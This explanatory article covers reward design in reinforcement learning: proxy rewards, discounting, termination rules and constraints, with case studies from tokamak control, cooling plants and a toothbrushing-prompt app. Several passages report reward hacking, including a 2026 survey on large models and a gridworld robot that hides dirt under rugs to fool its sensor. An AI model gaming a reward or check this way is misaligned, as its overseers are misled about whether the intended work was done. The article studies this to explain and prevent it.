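# Reward specification in reinforcement learning and why techniques transfer poorly between application areas

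## Background: what a reward function tells a learning system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the system receives a number, called the reward, and training changes its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Researchers have used the method for board and video games, robots, online advertising and, more recently, the large language models behind chatbots.

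Reward specification is the work of turning a goal that people have in mind into a rule that a computer can apply at every step. Even experts often get it wrong. Another long-standing problem in reinforcement learning is that an algorithm, a group of settings or a style of reward that does well in one application area often does badly in the next. The two problems have a common cause in the way people come up with rewards.

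### States, actions and returns

When a robot learns to carry parcels around an office building, its control program is called the *agent*, and everything the program has to deal with (corridors, lifts, doors, people) is the *environment*. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, how full its battery is, whether it holds a parcel and who is in the way. An *action* is something the program can do in that state, such as rolling forward, waiting or releasing the parcel. Training changes the *policy*, which is the rule that picks an action in each state.

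Researchers describe a reinforcement learning task as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) lists the six usual components of an MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a distribution of starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything that bears on what happens next. For example, if a broken lift would affect what happens next, the state has to include whether the lift is working.

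The reward function *r* takes the state, the action and the next state, and gives back one number. For the robot it might give 10 when a parcel reaches the right desk and −0.1 for every other step. Training does not aim at these numbers one at a time. It aims at the *return*, which is their sum over a whole run, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

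Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Reaching the reward sooner therefore scores slightly higher, even though the reward function has no explicit term for speed. The discount factor can also have much larger effects.

A learning algorithm runs a policy, records the sequence of states, actions and rewards, and uses that record to estimate the return each action leads to. It then shifts the policy toward the actions with higher estimates and repeats the cycle many times.

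In the basic form of reinforcement learning, the reward is the only information about the goal that enters training. If a building's owner cares about scratched walls but no term of the reward depends on them, a policy that scrapes along the plaster scores as well as one that keeps its distance.

### What people want, what they measure and what they train on

People use "the objective" of a learning system to mean any of three things, and switching between them causes a good deal of confusion.

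The first is what people want. The building's staff want their parcels delivered soon and in one piece, and they don't want to trip over the robot. The facilities manager wants the robot to last five years. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a much longer list for a self-driving car, where the interested parties include passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and people who live along the road. The weight each party deserves varies between vehicles, and even between regions for the same car. Knox and colleagues looked for research on how to measure whether a numerical score conforms to the interests of all these people, and found none.

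Nobody can compute "what people want", so people choose a *task metric* to judge whether the job was done well. The facilities manager might use the share of parcels that arrive undamaged within fifteen minutes. Such a metric scores a finished run.

The *training reward* is usually different from the manager's metric. The metric gives no feedback until a delivery is over, and an untrained robot moving at random may never complete one. So the engineer trains the robot on a reward that gives more frequent feedback: 10 for a delivery, 0.2 for every metre gained toward the desk, and −5 for a collision. Booth and colleagues describe this substitution as common practice, because metrics that only record success or failure are hard to learn from.

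Sometimes the metric does not fit the form of a reward function. Murphy gives the example of an instruction in the video game Minecraft to shear a sheep and obtain wool, where a single moment of play may not show whether the player has done it. The manager's fifteen-minute limit raises the same difficulty unless the engineer adds a clock to the state. These cases raise the older question of whether a reward can express every goal. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed in 2004 that all goals and purposes come down to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, a claim now known as the reward hypothesis. Murphy concludes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes", which is fair but of little help to the engineer.

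What a reward does accomplish, whatever its origin, is to put policies in order. Knox and colleagues make this the centre of their account. Averaging the return over many runs gives each policy a score, and the scores rank all possible policies from best to worst. Multiply every reward by two and the ranking stays as it was. Change the ranking, and in general the learner ends up with different behaviour. A perfect optimiser is no protection here, since it will find the top of whatever ranking the designers wrote down. (Control engineers do the same thing with the sign reversed: they minimise a *cost* where reinforcement learning maximises a reward.)

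### Misspecification, reward hacking and plain failure to learn

A criterion is *misspecified* when it differs from what its designers wanted in a way that changes which policies rank as better. A *proxy reward* is a measurable stand-in for an outcome that is hard to measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) applies the same test to proxy rewards, calling a proxy misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's preference order.

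*Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the written reward while serving the intended goal worse. It is something a trained policy does, whereas misspecification is a property of the reward rule that a careful reader could in principle find before training. A misspecified reward may cause no visible harm for a long time if training does not reach the policies it overrates. According to the survey, a rising proxy reward usually accompanies real improvement early in training, but strong optimisation later pushes the policy toward unusual outputs that the proxy scores inaccurately.

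*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) presents a case small enough to inspect completely. A simulated cleaning robot moves on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin, or cover it with a rug. The intended goal counts only dirt that reaches the bin, but the reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts squares with no visible dirt. Covering a dirty square therefore earns as much reward as cleaning it.

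Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt reached the sensor's maximum of 24 and disposed of nothing. The policy that took dirt to the bin reached 23.9 and disposed of 3.6 pieces on average. The two scores are nearly the same, and discounting gives covering an advantage, because a robot that lays a rug can move to the next dirty square without a trip to the bin.

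Osei then trained a neural network on the sensor's reward, with a small bonus for moving toward the dirt or the bin. After 500 practice runs, the network scored 23 on the sensor, with two rugs down and nothing in the bin. The example is artificial, because Osei put the gap there on purpose and trained on one fixed layout. It shows how hacking comes about but not how common it is.

However, bad behaviour does not prove that the reward is bad. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a paper on a classroom tool, demonstrates this. The setting is again a grid of 25 squares. The agent starts in one corner, and the goal, worth +10, is eight steps away in the opposite corner. Two pits are only four steps from the start. Falling into a pit normally gives a reward of −10, and all other steps give −0.1. Reaching the goal or a pit ends the run. The discount factor is 0.95.

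Students can edit these numbers, and a favourite experiment is to make the pit pay. One can work out by hand what ought to happen. Going to the goal means seven steps at −0.1 and then the 10:

$$-0.1\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^6) + 10\,\gamma^7 \approx 6.38$$

Going to a pit that pays *R* means three steps at −0.1 and then *R*:

$$-0.1\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2) + R\,\gamma^3 \approx 0.857R - 0.285$$

With *R* = 5 the pit is worth about 4.0, so the best policy still walks to the goal. With *R* = 20 the pit is worth 16.86, and the best policy jumps in. The two routes are worth the same at *R* = 7.774.

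Jueng trained agents at both settings with Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each square. All ten training runs at each setting produced an agent that goes to the pit, but for different reasons. At +20, the reward was misspecified, and the algorithm learned the best policy for that reward. At +5, the algorithm failed to learn the best policy. The pit is close and ends the run, so the agent rarely reached the goal, and the goal's higher value seldom entered the table. Watching the agents would not reveal this difference. Jueng admits to first mistaking the +5 case for reward hacking, and discovered the error only by computing the best possible policy and comparing it with what the agent had learned.

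The contrast is slightly less clean than it looks, because an edit to +5 changes the lower part of the ranking even though it leaves the top alone. Falling into the pit now ranks above wandering without arriving anywhere, which it did not under the normal rules. This would not affect a perfect optimiser, but it did affect Q-learning with limited practice. Whether a flaw in a reward does damage can therefore depend on the learner. The remedy that worked in the classroom, computing the best policy, is seldom available elsewhere. It is possible for 25 squares but not for a robot in a real building, where the transition probabilities are unknown.

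An agent can fail to learn even from a correctly specified reward. Murphy's main example is *sparse reward*, where nearly every step earns zero and the agent gets feedback only when it happens to succeed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly matched to the designer's intent and rewards that match it well but give too little to learn from. The engineer's 0.2 per metre is meant to get around this problem as a *shaping reward*, an extra reward that speeds up learning without measuring success. A careless shaping reward reintroduces misspecification.

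### Transferring a policy and transferring a technique

"Transfer" also has two meanings that are worth keeping apart.

*Policy transfer* means using a trained policy or model on a task it was not trained on. Researchers usually mean this when they write about transfer. *Transferring Multiple Policies to Hotstart Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that learners usually transfer their output, either a policy or its table of estimated returns, and that the old policy then either guides exploration in the new task or gives the new learner something to start from and imitate. Without such help, the results can be poor. In one experiment in *ASPECT* (2026), a policy that had learned to find a blue box in a simulated 3D world had to find a yellow toy duck instead. It scored 2.80 because it had come to depend on what the blue box looked like, while a copy that was then fully trained with the duck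 scored 10.00. The paper's own language-based method scored 8.40 with no training on the duck.

*Technique transfer* means reusing an algorithm, its settings or a reward recipe in a new application area and training a new policy there from scratch. An engineer who has a good warehouse robot and now wants one for a hospital will typically start with the same algorithm and the same *hyperparameters* (the settings that people choose before training, such as how large a correction the algorithm makes after each experience). *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) makes this practice systematic. It pools earlier tuning experiments from many environments and uses the median of each setting as the default in environments that were not used to choose it.

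Formal treatments tend to overlook this second kind of reuse. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines transfer as learning a policy for a target task using information from source tasks. It classes training on the target's feedback alone as ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses no source information. The hospital robot seems to fall into that class, even though its engineer brought a great deal over from the warehouse. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) warns that moving an algorithm from the benchmark where it was evaluated to another environment "can be rather complex". It also repeats a remark made almost thirty years earlier, that applying reinforcement learning takes as much art as science, and judges it still true. *Building2Building* (2026) points out that most benchmarks for studying generalisation consist of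 video games or robotics tasks, so it is unclear whether the gains hold elsewhere.

Both kinds of transfer are relevant to why success in one area carries over so poorly to another, but technique transfer is more closely tied to reward design, because a reward recipe is one of the techniques people carry over. Booth and colleagues call the combination of algorithm, hyperparameters and environment in which someone uses a reward function its *learning context*. Designers mostly choose a reward by trying several versions in one learning context and keeping the one that does best. When Booth and colleagues ranked many candidate rewards by the task performance they led to, and then changed the algorithm or a single hyperparameter, the new ranking was largely unrelated to the old one. Their evidence comes from one small gridworld, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

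The engineer chose the delivery robot's 0.2 per metre in the same way, adjusting it until one algorithm, with one set of hyperparameters, did well in corridors of a certain length. Anyone who reuses the number in another building is using a value tuned to that algorithm, those hyperparameters and those corridors. If the new robot then behaves badly, they cannot tell from its behaviour alone whether the reward ranks the wrong policy first or the learner has failed to find the right one.

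## How domain experts and engineers write a reward function

Most reinforcement learning researchers never have to choose a number like the delivery robot's 0.2 per metre. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that they mostly report results on established benchmarks, which already include a reward function. In a real application somebody has to write one, and Roy counts this among the main factors in whether a project succeeds. Knox and colleagues found that the field's standard textbook has only four paragraphs on designing a reward when no performance measure exists yet.

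Writing a reward function usually takes at least two kinds of knowledge. A domain expert knows what a good result looks like, what goes wrong and who complains when it does. An engineer knows what the learning algorithm can use. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, adds business staff, who judge whether the project is worth its cost. Taylor also lists as an open question how engineers should draw out what the experts know.

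### From a list of outcomes to one number

Domain experts and engineers start by listing the outcomes that matter and the people they matter to. For a self-driving car, Knox and colleagues list progress toward the destination, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. For the delivery robot, the facilities manager might name speed, breakages and near misses. Experts tend to leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention, such as not parking in front of a fire door, and an engineer who has never worked in the building has no reason to add it.

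Each outcome then needs a quantity that a computer can read while the robot is running. The manager can tell a rough delivery from the state of the parcel. The engineer knows that the robot carries an accelerometer, so they agree to penalise hard jolts. Along the way they lose something the manager knew, which is that a box of paper can take a jolt and a box of glassware cannot. (For language models, the expert's contribution is often a written grading rubric.)

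Experts and engineers must next put time, jolts and collisions on one scale. Knox and colleagues propose money as the unit for driving. This works well for fuel and repairs, but someone still has to assign a monetary value to harms such as frightening a cyclist.

The expert's knowledge and the engineer's are hardest to combine when the weights are chosen. If a delivery earns 10 and a collision earns −5, a delivery robot that bumps into one person on every trip earns a net reward of 5 per trip, before counting the metres. The manager would surely refuse that trade, but nobody asked about it in those terms. Knox and colleagues note that people can sometimes easily say which of two runs is better but struggle to give mutually consistent scores. The expert can supply comparisons, but the engineer needs numbers and usually makes them up.

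### Train, watch, revise

After setting the weights, the engineer trains a policy, watches what it does, changes the reward and trains again. Booth and colleagues asked 24 experienced practitioners how they had designed their latest reward function, and 92% said by trial and error. Knox and colleagues found the same in research on self-driving cars. Researchers behind eight papers described their process, and all had started with a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or terms until the car drove acceptably. Both samples are small, and the driving figure covers only researchers who shared their process. Still, neither group found another method in common use.

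Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, write reward functions in one-hour sessions. The agent lived in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal was to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and could also choose the algorithm and its settings. On average they tried 4.1 different rewards. Half of them named a specific fault at least once before making a change. Others guessed. One participant said of a value, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

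Most participants (83%) set the numbers by asking how good each situation was in itself. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, that being both is worst, and that quenching thirst matters more than quenching hunger. The resulting reward was 1.0 for neither, −1.0 for both, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, and −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry. But the agent maximises the sum of rewards over time, so its best policy is to stay at the water and drink, repeatedly collecting 0.3 and never eating. Only 30% of participants remarked on how rewards add up over time. Engineers can therefore write a faulty reward function even when the goal is clear.

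Revising a reward after watching a policy can be reasonable. Knox and colleagues accept it when the designers have learned more about what they want by watching the behaviour, and change the reward only to reflect that. They also accept it for shaping rewards that the designers keep separate from the measure of success. They object to adjusting the task definition until one algorithm does well on it.

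Outsiders can seldom tell how a reward function was written, because papers often leave out parts of the specification. Knox and colleagues checked ten driving papers for the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end a run and the length of a time step. Only one paper described all four thoroughly, so they had to contact the researchers behind the other nine. An engineer who copies a reward from such a paper has to guess the rest of the specification, and those guesses can change which policy is best.

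### Fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold very hot plasma, an electrically charged gas. Physicists want to give the plasma different shapes because shape affects its stability and how well it keeps its heat. The conventional method uses several controllers, and each new shape takes much expert work. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022), a team from the company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne replaced these controllers with one neural network for most of each experiment. The network learned in a simulator, then ran on the Center's tokamak, TCV, without further training, setting the voltages for 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

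The designer of an experiment supplies targets that change over time. These include the plasma current, 32 points that the plasma's boundary should pass through and sometimes the position of an *X-point*, where the part of the magnetic field that shapes the plasma drops to zero. Degrave and colleagues considered it reasonable to aim for a current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and a boundary within 2 centimetres, and these tolerances are close to a task metric.

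The training reward has more parts. For an elongated plasma, its components covered the plasma current, the shape and the currents in the coils. At each step, a curve turns the error in each component into a mark between 0 and 1. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, describe a curve with two thresholds. An error *x* at or below the threshold "good" earns 1, and an error equal to "bad" earns 0.1. One can write this as

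$$q(x) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{2}{1+19^{\,(x-\text{good})/(\text{bad}-\text{good})}}\right)$$

A second formula combines the marks into one reward:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, q_i\, e^{\alpha q_i}}{\sum_i w_i\, e^{\alpha q_i}}$$

The weights *w* set the importance of each component, and α sets how much the lowest score dominates the reward. If plasma current scores 0.9 and shape scores 0.3, with equal weights, the reward at α = 0 is their average, 0.6. At α = −5 it is about 0.33, so the good current hardly makes up for the poor shape. A physicist may well have an opinion on whether it should, but is unlikely to express it as a value of α.

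Some terms came from the equipment's quirks. TCV's power supplies can stick at zero when a coil's current changes direction and the controller commands too little voltage. Degrave and colleagues therefore marked currents near zero as undesirable, and the policy learned to apply more voltage when the current changed direction. They also used penalties and ended episodes early to keep the policy away from conditions that the simulator models badly. The reward therefore depends on one laboratory's power supplies and one simulator's weaknesses, as well as the physicists' goals.

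The results were good in a test that took the plasma through a series of changes, with typical errors of 0.62 kiloamperes in the current and 0.75 centimetres in the boundary. The team also held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once, using a reward only for keeping each in position while its current rose. Their paper gives the reward, discount factor, termination rules and time step, which is more than most of the driving papers gave.

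Tracey and colleagues, a largely overlapping group, then revised the reward to improve accuracy. The original thresholds for the boundary were 0.005 and 0.05, evidently in metres, so a boundary 0.4 centimetres off target already received the full reward and the policy gained nothing by reducing the error further. They changed the thresholds to 0 and 2.5 centimetres. On the simple task of holding one shape, the average boundary error in simulation fell from 0.57 to 0.20 centimetres.

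The same change to the reward made control less accurate on a harder task, even with the same algorithm and simulated machine. In a "snowflake" plasma, the controller has to create two X-points and bring them together. When the tighter thresholds were applied to the X-points from the start of training, their average error rose from 0.67 to 1.20 centimetres, and the boundary error rose from 1.1 to 4.5 centimetres. This happened because the tighter reward gives an untrained policy hardly any indication of how to improve. An error of 5 centimetres earns 0.1 under the old thresholds but only 0.006 under the new ones, and the reward curve is almost flat there. Training first with the loose reward and then with the tight one reduced the X-point error to 0.29 centimetres, while extra training with the loose reward alone reduced it only to 0.54.

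On the real tokamak, the evidence is mixed and comes from single runs. When holding a shape, the policy trained with the tighter reward had a boundary error of 0.86 centimetres, compared with 0.70 for a policy trained with the old reward and the same updated software. In simulation, the tighter reward had produced the smaller error. For the snowflake, the X-point error fell from 3.66 centimetres in an earlier experiment to 1.74, but the training software had also improved, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the reward. The controller also lost the plasma after 0.58 seconds. Tracey and colleagues concluded that, for holding a shape, the mismatch between simulator and machine now mattered more than further gains in simulation.

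Other groups have since taken up the method. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies it to another tokamak, DIII-D, with a different simulator. Two papers from August 2026 concern EXL-50U: *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* and *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U*. Degrave and colleagues expected the learning algorithm to need little change on a new tokamak, but wrote that the rewards and targets would need updating to fit its geometry and the plasma shapes its physicists want.

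### Cooling for commercial buildings

The obvious quantity to minimise in a large building's cooling plant is energy use, but the plant also has to keep people comfortable and the equipment safe. A designer could subtract a penalty for discomfort from the reward, but would then need to decide how many kilowatt-hours of savings would justify overheating an office.

Luo, Mankowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, avoided much of that problem. Their team, from DeepMind, Google and the building management systems provider Trane Technologies, ran live experiments at two sites. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the system excludes actions that would break the safety limits, then picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, apart from occasional exploration. The building's existing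 controllers stay in place, and the learned system recommends their target settings. If it finds no safe action, it returns control to the building's normal operating rules.

This arrangement suits the people who run cooling plants, because they already work with limits and can state one without converting it into units of energy. The learned part has to predict energy use, which meters record. Luo and colleagues report remaining difficulties, including learning from existing records, evaluating a policy and keeping within the constraints.

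Energy savings were about 13% at a mixed-use commercial building and 9% at a university's cooling plant. The March 2026 economics survey still classifies these as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's better-known data-centre cooling as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that a learned policy, rather than ordinary predictive control, ran the cooling.

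### Prompts to brush teeth

Oralytics is a phone-based system that uses a reinforcement learning algorithm to decide when to prompt people to brush their teeth. The goal is good brushing over many months. A prompt may help tonight, but too many make people ignore the messages or delete the app.

In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Murphy and colleagues (2022) designed a reward that credits high-quality brushing and discourages burdening the user. Knowledge of dental care can settle what counts as good brushing but not how heavily to weigh an unwanted message, so the team built a simulated test bed and compared candidate settings there before deployment.

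The burden term also compensates for the designers' deliberate choice of an algorithm that considers only a prompt's immediate effect on brushing. Suppose a prompt adds 10 seconds of brushing tonight but wears the person out a little, so they brush 15 seconds less over the following week. Without the burden term, the algorithm would value the prompt at +10, although its real value is −5. A more elaborate algorithm could in principle learn the delayed effect from experience, but someone who brushes twice a day provides only about sixty decisions a month, and the records are noisy. With so little data, estimates of delayed effects would vary widely, and so would the choice of prompts. Degrave and colleagues, by contrast, ran 5,000 simulators in parallel, with 10,000 decisions in every simulated second.

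The designers can instead keep the algorithm simple and subtract a fixed penalty for burden, 15 in this example. The algorithm then gets the right answer for a typical user but the wrong one for someone who never tires of messages, and more data alone will not correct the penalty. Statisticians call this systematic error *bias*. The designers accept some of it in exchange for an algorithm that behaves steadily and runs without supervision.

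The extreme version of this simplification is a *contextual bandit*, a learner that treats each decision as a separate task and ignores its effect on later states. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a Markov decision process that lasts one step. The paper groups health apps with recommender systems and online marketplaces because they all learn by trying things on people, who may leave if the system tries the wrong things. A shop's recommendation system changes what customers want next, so a one-step model of it is strictly wrong, but it can still be the better choice when there is too little data to model those later effects.

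Trella, Zhang and colleagues have since deployed Oralytics in a registered trial, then used a re-sampling analysis to check their design decisions (*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, 2024). Gazi and colleagues cite five reports from 2024 and 2025 of trials in which reinforcement learning personalised health support, but say that unsolved problems still limit wider use.

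In their account, revision continues for as long as the system is in service. The algorithm learns while people use it, then researchers analyse the data and redesign the algorithm before the next deployment. They may also have to reconsider the reward, because the new users differ from the old ones and because a few years of change in phones and health care can alter what the system can measure and how people respond to a prompt.

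## Discounting, termination, constraints and risk

Which policy is best depends on the reward function, the discount factor, the rule that ends a run, and how the designers score a policy whose results vary between runs (the default is to average them). Together, these form the *optimisation criterion*. Domain experts seldom hear about any part of it except the reward.

### How far ahead the learner looks

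Suppose the delivery robot can take one of two jobs. Option A pays 1 at each of steps 0 to 4. Option B pays nothing until step 20 and then pays 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, B is clearly better:

$$A = 1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\gamma^4 \approx 4.90, \qquad B = 10\,\gamma^{20} \approx 8.18$$

At a discount factor of 0.9, A is worth 4.10 and B is worth 1.22, so the preferred job changes to A even though the rewards are the same. The switch happens at a factor of about 0.962, which a facilities manager would not think to mention.

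The effect of a discount factor is hard to judge from its value alone. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, suggests working out how long a reward takes to lose 90% of its value. At ten time steps a second, a rate driving researchers often use, this takes 2.2 seconds for a factor of 0.9, 23 seconds for 0.99 and almost four minutes for 0.999. A car trained at 0.99 therefore gives a reward one minute away about 0.25% of its full weight. If an engineer doubles the number of decisions per second but keeps the factor at 0.99, a reward loses its value twice as fast.

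Engineers still lower the factor, because distant consequences are hard to learn. A return that extends far into the future includes the effects of many chance events, so estimates of it vary widely from run to run. A lower factor removes much of that noise, but it also removes the distant rewards. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) studies temporal-difference methods, which update the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next. For several of these methods, it shows that lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding a regularisation term, a penalty that keeps a learner from fitting chance patterns in its data. The paper's experiments suggest that the benefit depends strongly on the amount and distribution of the data. The Oralytics designers made a similar trade-off when they chose an algorithm that ignores delayed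 effects.

Knox therefore distinguishes two discount factors. The task's discount factor determines how to score a finished policy, while the algorithm's is a hyperparameter, usually 0.99 or less in deep reinforcement learning papers. This distinction explains why researchers train with discounting and then report the undiscounted total, such as the score in a game. People care about the total, and the discounted return is a substitute that the algorithm can learn from. But optimizing the substitute can lower the total. A learner that uses a discount factor of 0.9 will choose option A and collect 5 when 10 was available, and further training will only reinforce that choice.

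For tasks that end by themselves, Knox recommends leaving discounting out of the task definition. People do not judge outcomes on an exponential scale, and an undiscounted return is easier to interpret. For instance, if a robot receives a reward of -1 for every step until it arrives, the return is the negative of its travel time.

### When a run ends

An undiscounted return makes the termination rule very important. Let the robot receive −1 per step, +10 for arriving, which takes 40 steps, and −20 for a crash, which ends the run:

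$$\text{arrive: } 40\times(-1)+10=-30 \qquad\qquad \text{crash on the first step: } -1-20=-21$$

The best policy is to crash immediately, because that spares the robot 39 further step penalties. This is true even though the three numbers look reasonable and the crash penalty is twice the delivery reward. To make arriving the better choice, the crash penalty has to exceed 29. In a larger building where the trip takes 100 steps, it has to exceed 89, so a penalty that works in the first building can fail in the second.

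One possible repair is to add 1 to every step's reward, which removes the step penalty but also the robot's incentive to arrive sooner. Arriving then earns 10 and crashing earns −20, however many steps the robot takes. Knox points out that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policies unchanged if all possible runs from a given state have the same length. Tasks with a goal or a way to fail usually do not meet that condition.

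Discounting can hide the fault. With a discount factor of 0.9, arriving is worth −9.7 and an immediate crash is still worth −21, so the best policy is to drive to the desk, though this beats standing still forever by only 0.3. With a factor of 0.99, arriving is worth −26.3 and crashing is best again. An engineer who raised the factor to make the robot give more weight to later rewards would get a robot that drives into walls. The engineer might well blame the learning algorithm.

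Simulators also stop runs for convenience, say after 200 steps, and the software must treat this differently from a crash. No rewards or penalties can follow a crash, so the value of the future is zero. After a time limit, the robot would have continued, so the learner should add its estimate of the last state's value. If the code treats a time limit as a crash, the robot will seem to avoid further step penalties by running until the limit.

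Some tasks have no natural end. A cooling plant runs day and night, and a discounted return puts most of its weight on the period just after someone switches the controller on. The *average reward* criterion instead scores a policy π by what it earns per step in the long run:

$$\rho(\pi)=\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r_t\right]$$

A small example from Knox shows how discounted and average reward can favor different policies. From a junction, an agent can take a loop that gives rewards of 1 and then 0, or another that gives 0 and then 2. The best policy under discounting takes the first loop if the discount factor is below 0.5 and the second if it is above 0.5. Average reward favors the second loop, which averages 1 per step compared with 0.5 for the first, and doesn't require choosing a discount factor.

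Knox also relays a 2019 argument by Naik and colleagues. Most learners use a neural network that cannot represent every policy. Among the policies it can represent, the one with the highest discounted return may depend on the starting state, so that none is best everywhere. Weighting the starting states does not solve this, because a system that runs forever may never return to the states near its start. Average reward gives each policy a single score, which makes it the natural choice for an expert whose system runs continuously and whose first hour matters no more than any other.

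A loss that happens only once does not affect the long-run average reward, so a policy that ruins a compressor on its first day can score as well as one that does not. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) also notes that algorithms for average reward have no performance guarantees without extra assumptions about the environment.

### Limits, bad luck and competing goals

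Many experts think in limits, not prices, as the operators of cooling plants do. A *constrained* Markov decision process lets them state a limit directly. The learner maximises the expected return J_r while keeping the expected total of a separate cost, J_c, at or below a limit *d*. Algorithms often handle this with a *Lagrangian*, which turns the limit into an adjustable penalty:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \ J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

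The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. The expert supplies the limit *d*, but nobody has to choose λ by hand, because the algorithm raises it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it while the policy is below the limit.

Writing a fixed λ into an ordinary reward can fail to reproduce a constraint. Suppose the robot can deliver 10 parcels an hour through a busy corridor, with 4 near misses, or 4 parcels an hour through a back corridor, with none. The manager allows an average of 2 near misses an hour. If λ, the penalty per near miss, is less than 1.5 parcels, the robot always uses the busy corridor and breaks the limit. If λ is more than 1.5, it always uses the back corridor and delivers fewer parcels than the limit allows. At exactly 1.5, every way of dividing its time between the corridors scores the same. The best permitted policy divides the time equally and delivers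 7 parcels an hour, but no fixed λ makes it the only optimal policy.

Osei's cleaning robot also shows that a penalty can discourage a behavior without preventing it. Osei counted one violation for each dirty square the robot covered with a rug, and another if it was still holding dirt when the run ended, with the penalty weight λ fixed at 2.0. The retrained robot covered nothing and put two of the four pieces of dirt in the bin, up from none before, but it finished the run still holding a third. A hard cap on violations would have guaranteed that any sensor gain above the cap came from binned dirt, because in this gridworld the gain always equals the number of pieces binned plus the number of violations. Osei proved this but did not train a robot under a cap. The improvement also cannot be credited to the penalty alone, because the retrained robot learned from 20 demonstrations of proper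 cleaning and had 300 more practice runs.

Even when properly enforced, a limit on J_c constrains only an average. If a single violation is unacceptable, the designers have to rule out the actions that could cause it, as Luo and colleagues did in their cooling controller.

Expected return also ignores risk. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5, but a cautious person might reasonably take the 5. An alternative measure, *conditional value at risk*, is the average return over the worst runs, for example the worst 5%. By that measure the reliable policy scores 5 and the gamble 0. Experts need a measure like this when avoiding a rare disaster matters more to them than doing well on a typical run. Learning from it takes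 many runs, because the other 95% of runs are left out of the score.

Changing a reward value can fix some problems with risk. In another of Knox's examples, a successful drive earns 10, a parked car earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that crashes on one drive in ten has an expected return of 4 and ranks above the parked car, although any sensible person would leave it parked. A crash penalty above 90 corrects the order. Published driving rewards contain similar errors. A new criterion is needed when the concern is the total accumulated over a run, because an ordinary reward for one step cannot depend on how the rest of the run has gone.

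Designers can also keep several rewards separate and choose a rule for comparing policies. A *lexicographic* rule can rank policies by safety and use speed only to break ties. A *max-min* rule ranks each policy by its lowest score on any reward, which suits a building where one department would otherwise get all the fast deliveries. Other *multi-objective* methods compute a range of policies with different trade-offs and let people pick one. These methods suit experts who find it easier to compare policies than to set weights, but they require more training.

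### Which goals a single reward can express

The reward hypothesis implies that a better-designed reward would have made all these alternatives unnecessary. In one precise form, the hypothesis is that every goal has a reward function under which one policy earns a higher expected return than another exactly when the first policy serves the goal better.

It is easy to prove the weaker claim that some reward makes a given policy optimal, if that policy always picks the same action in the same state. A reward of 1 for each action that matches the policy and 0 for all others is enough. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly. Their reason is that training rarely finds the best policy in complex tasks, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

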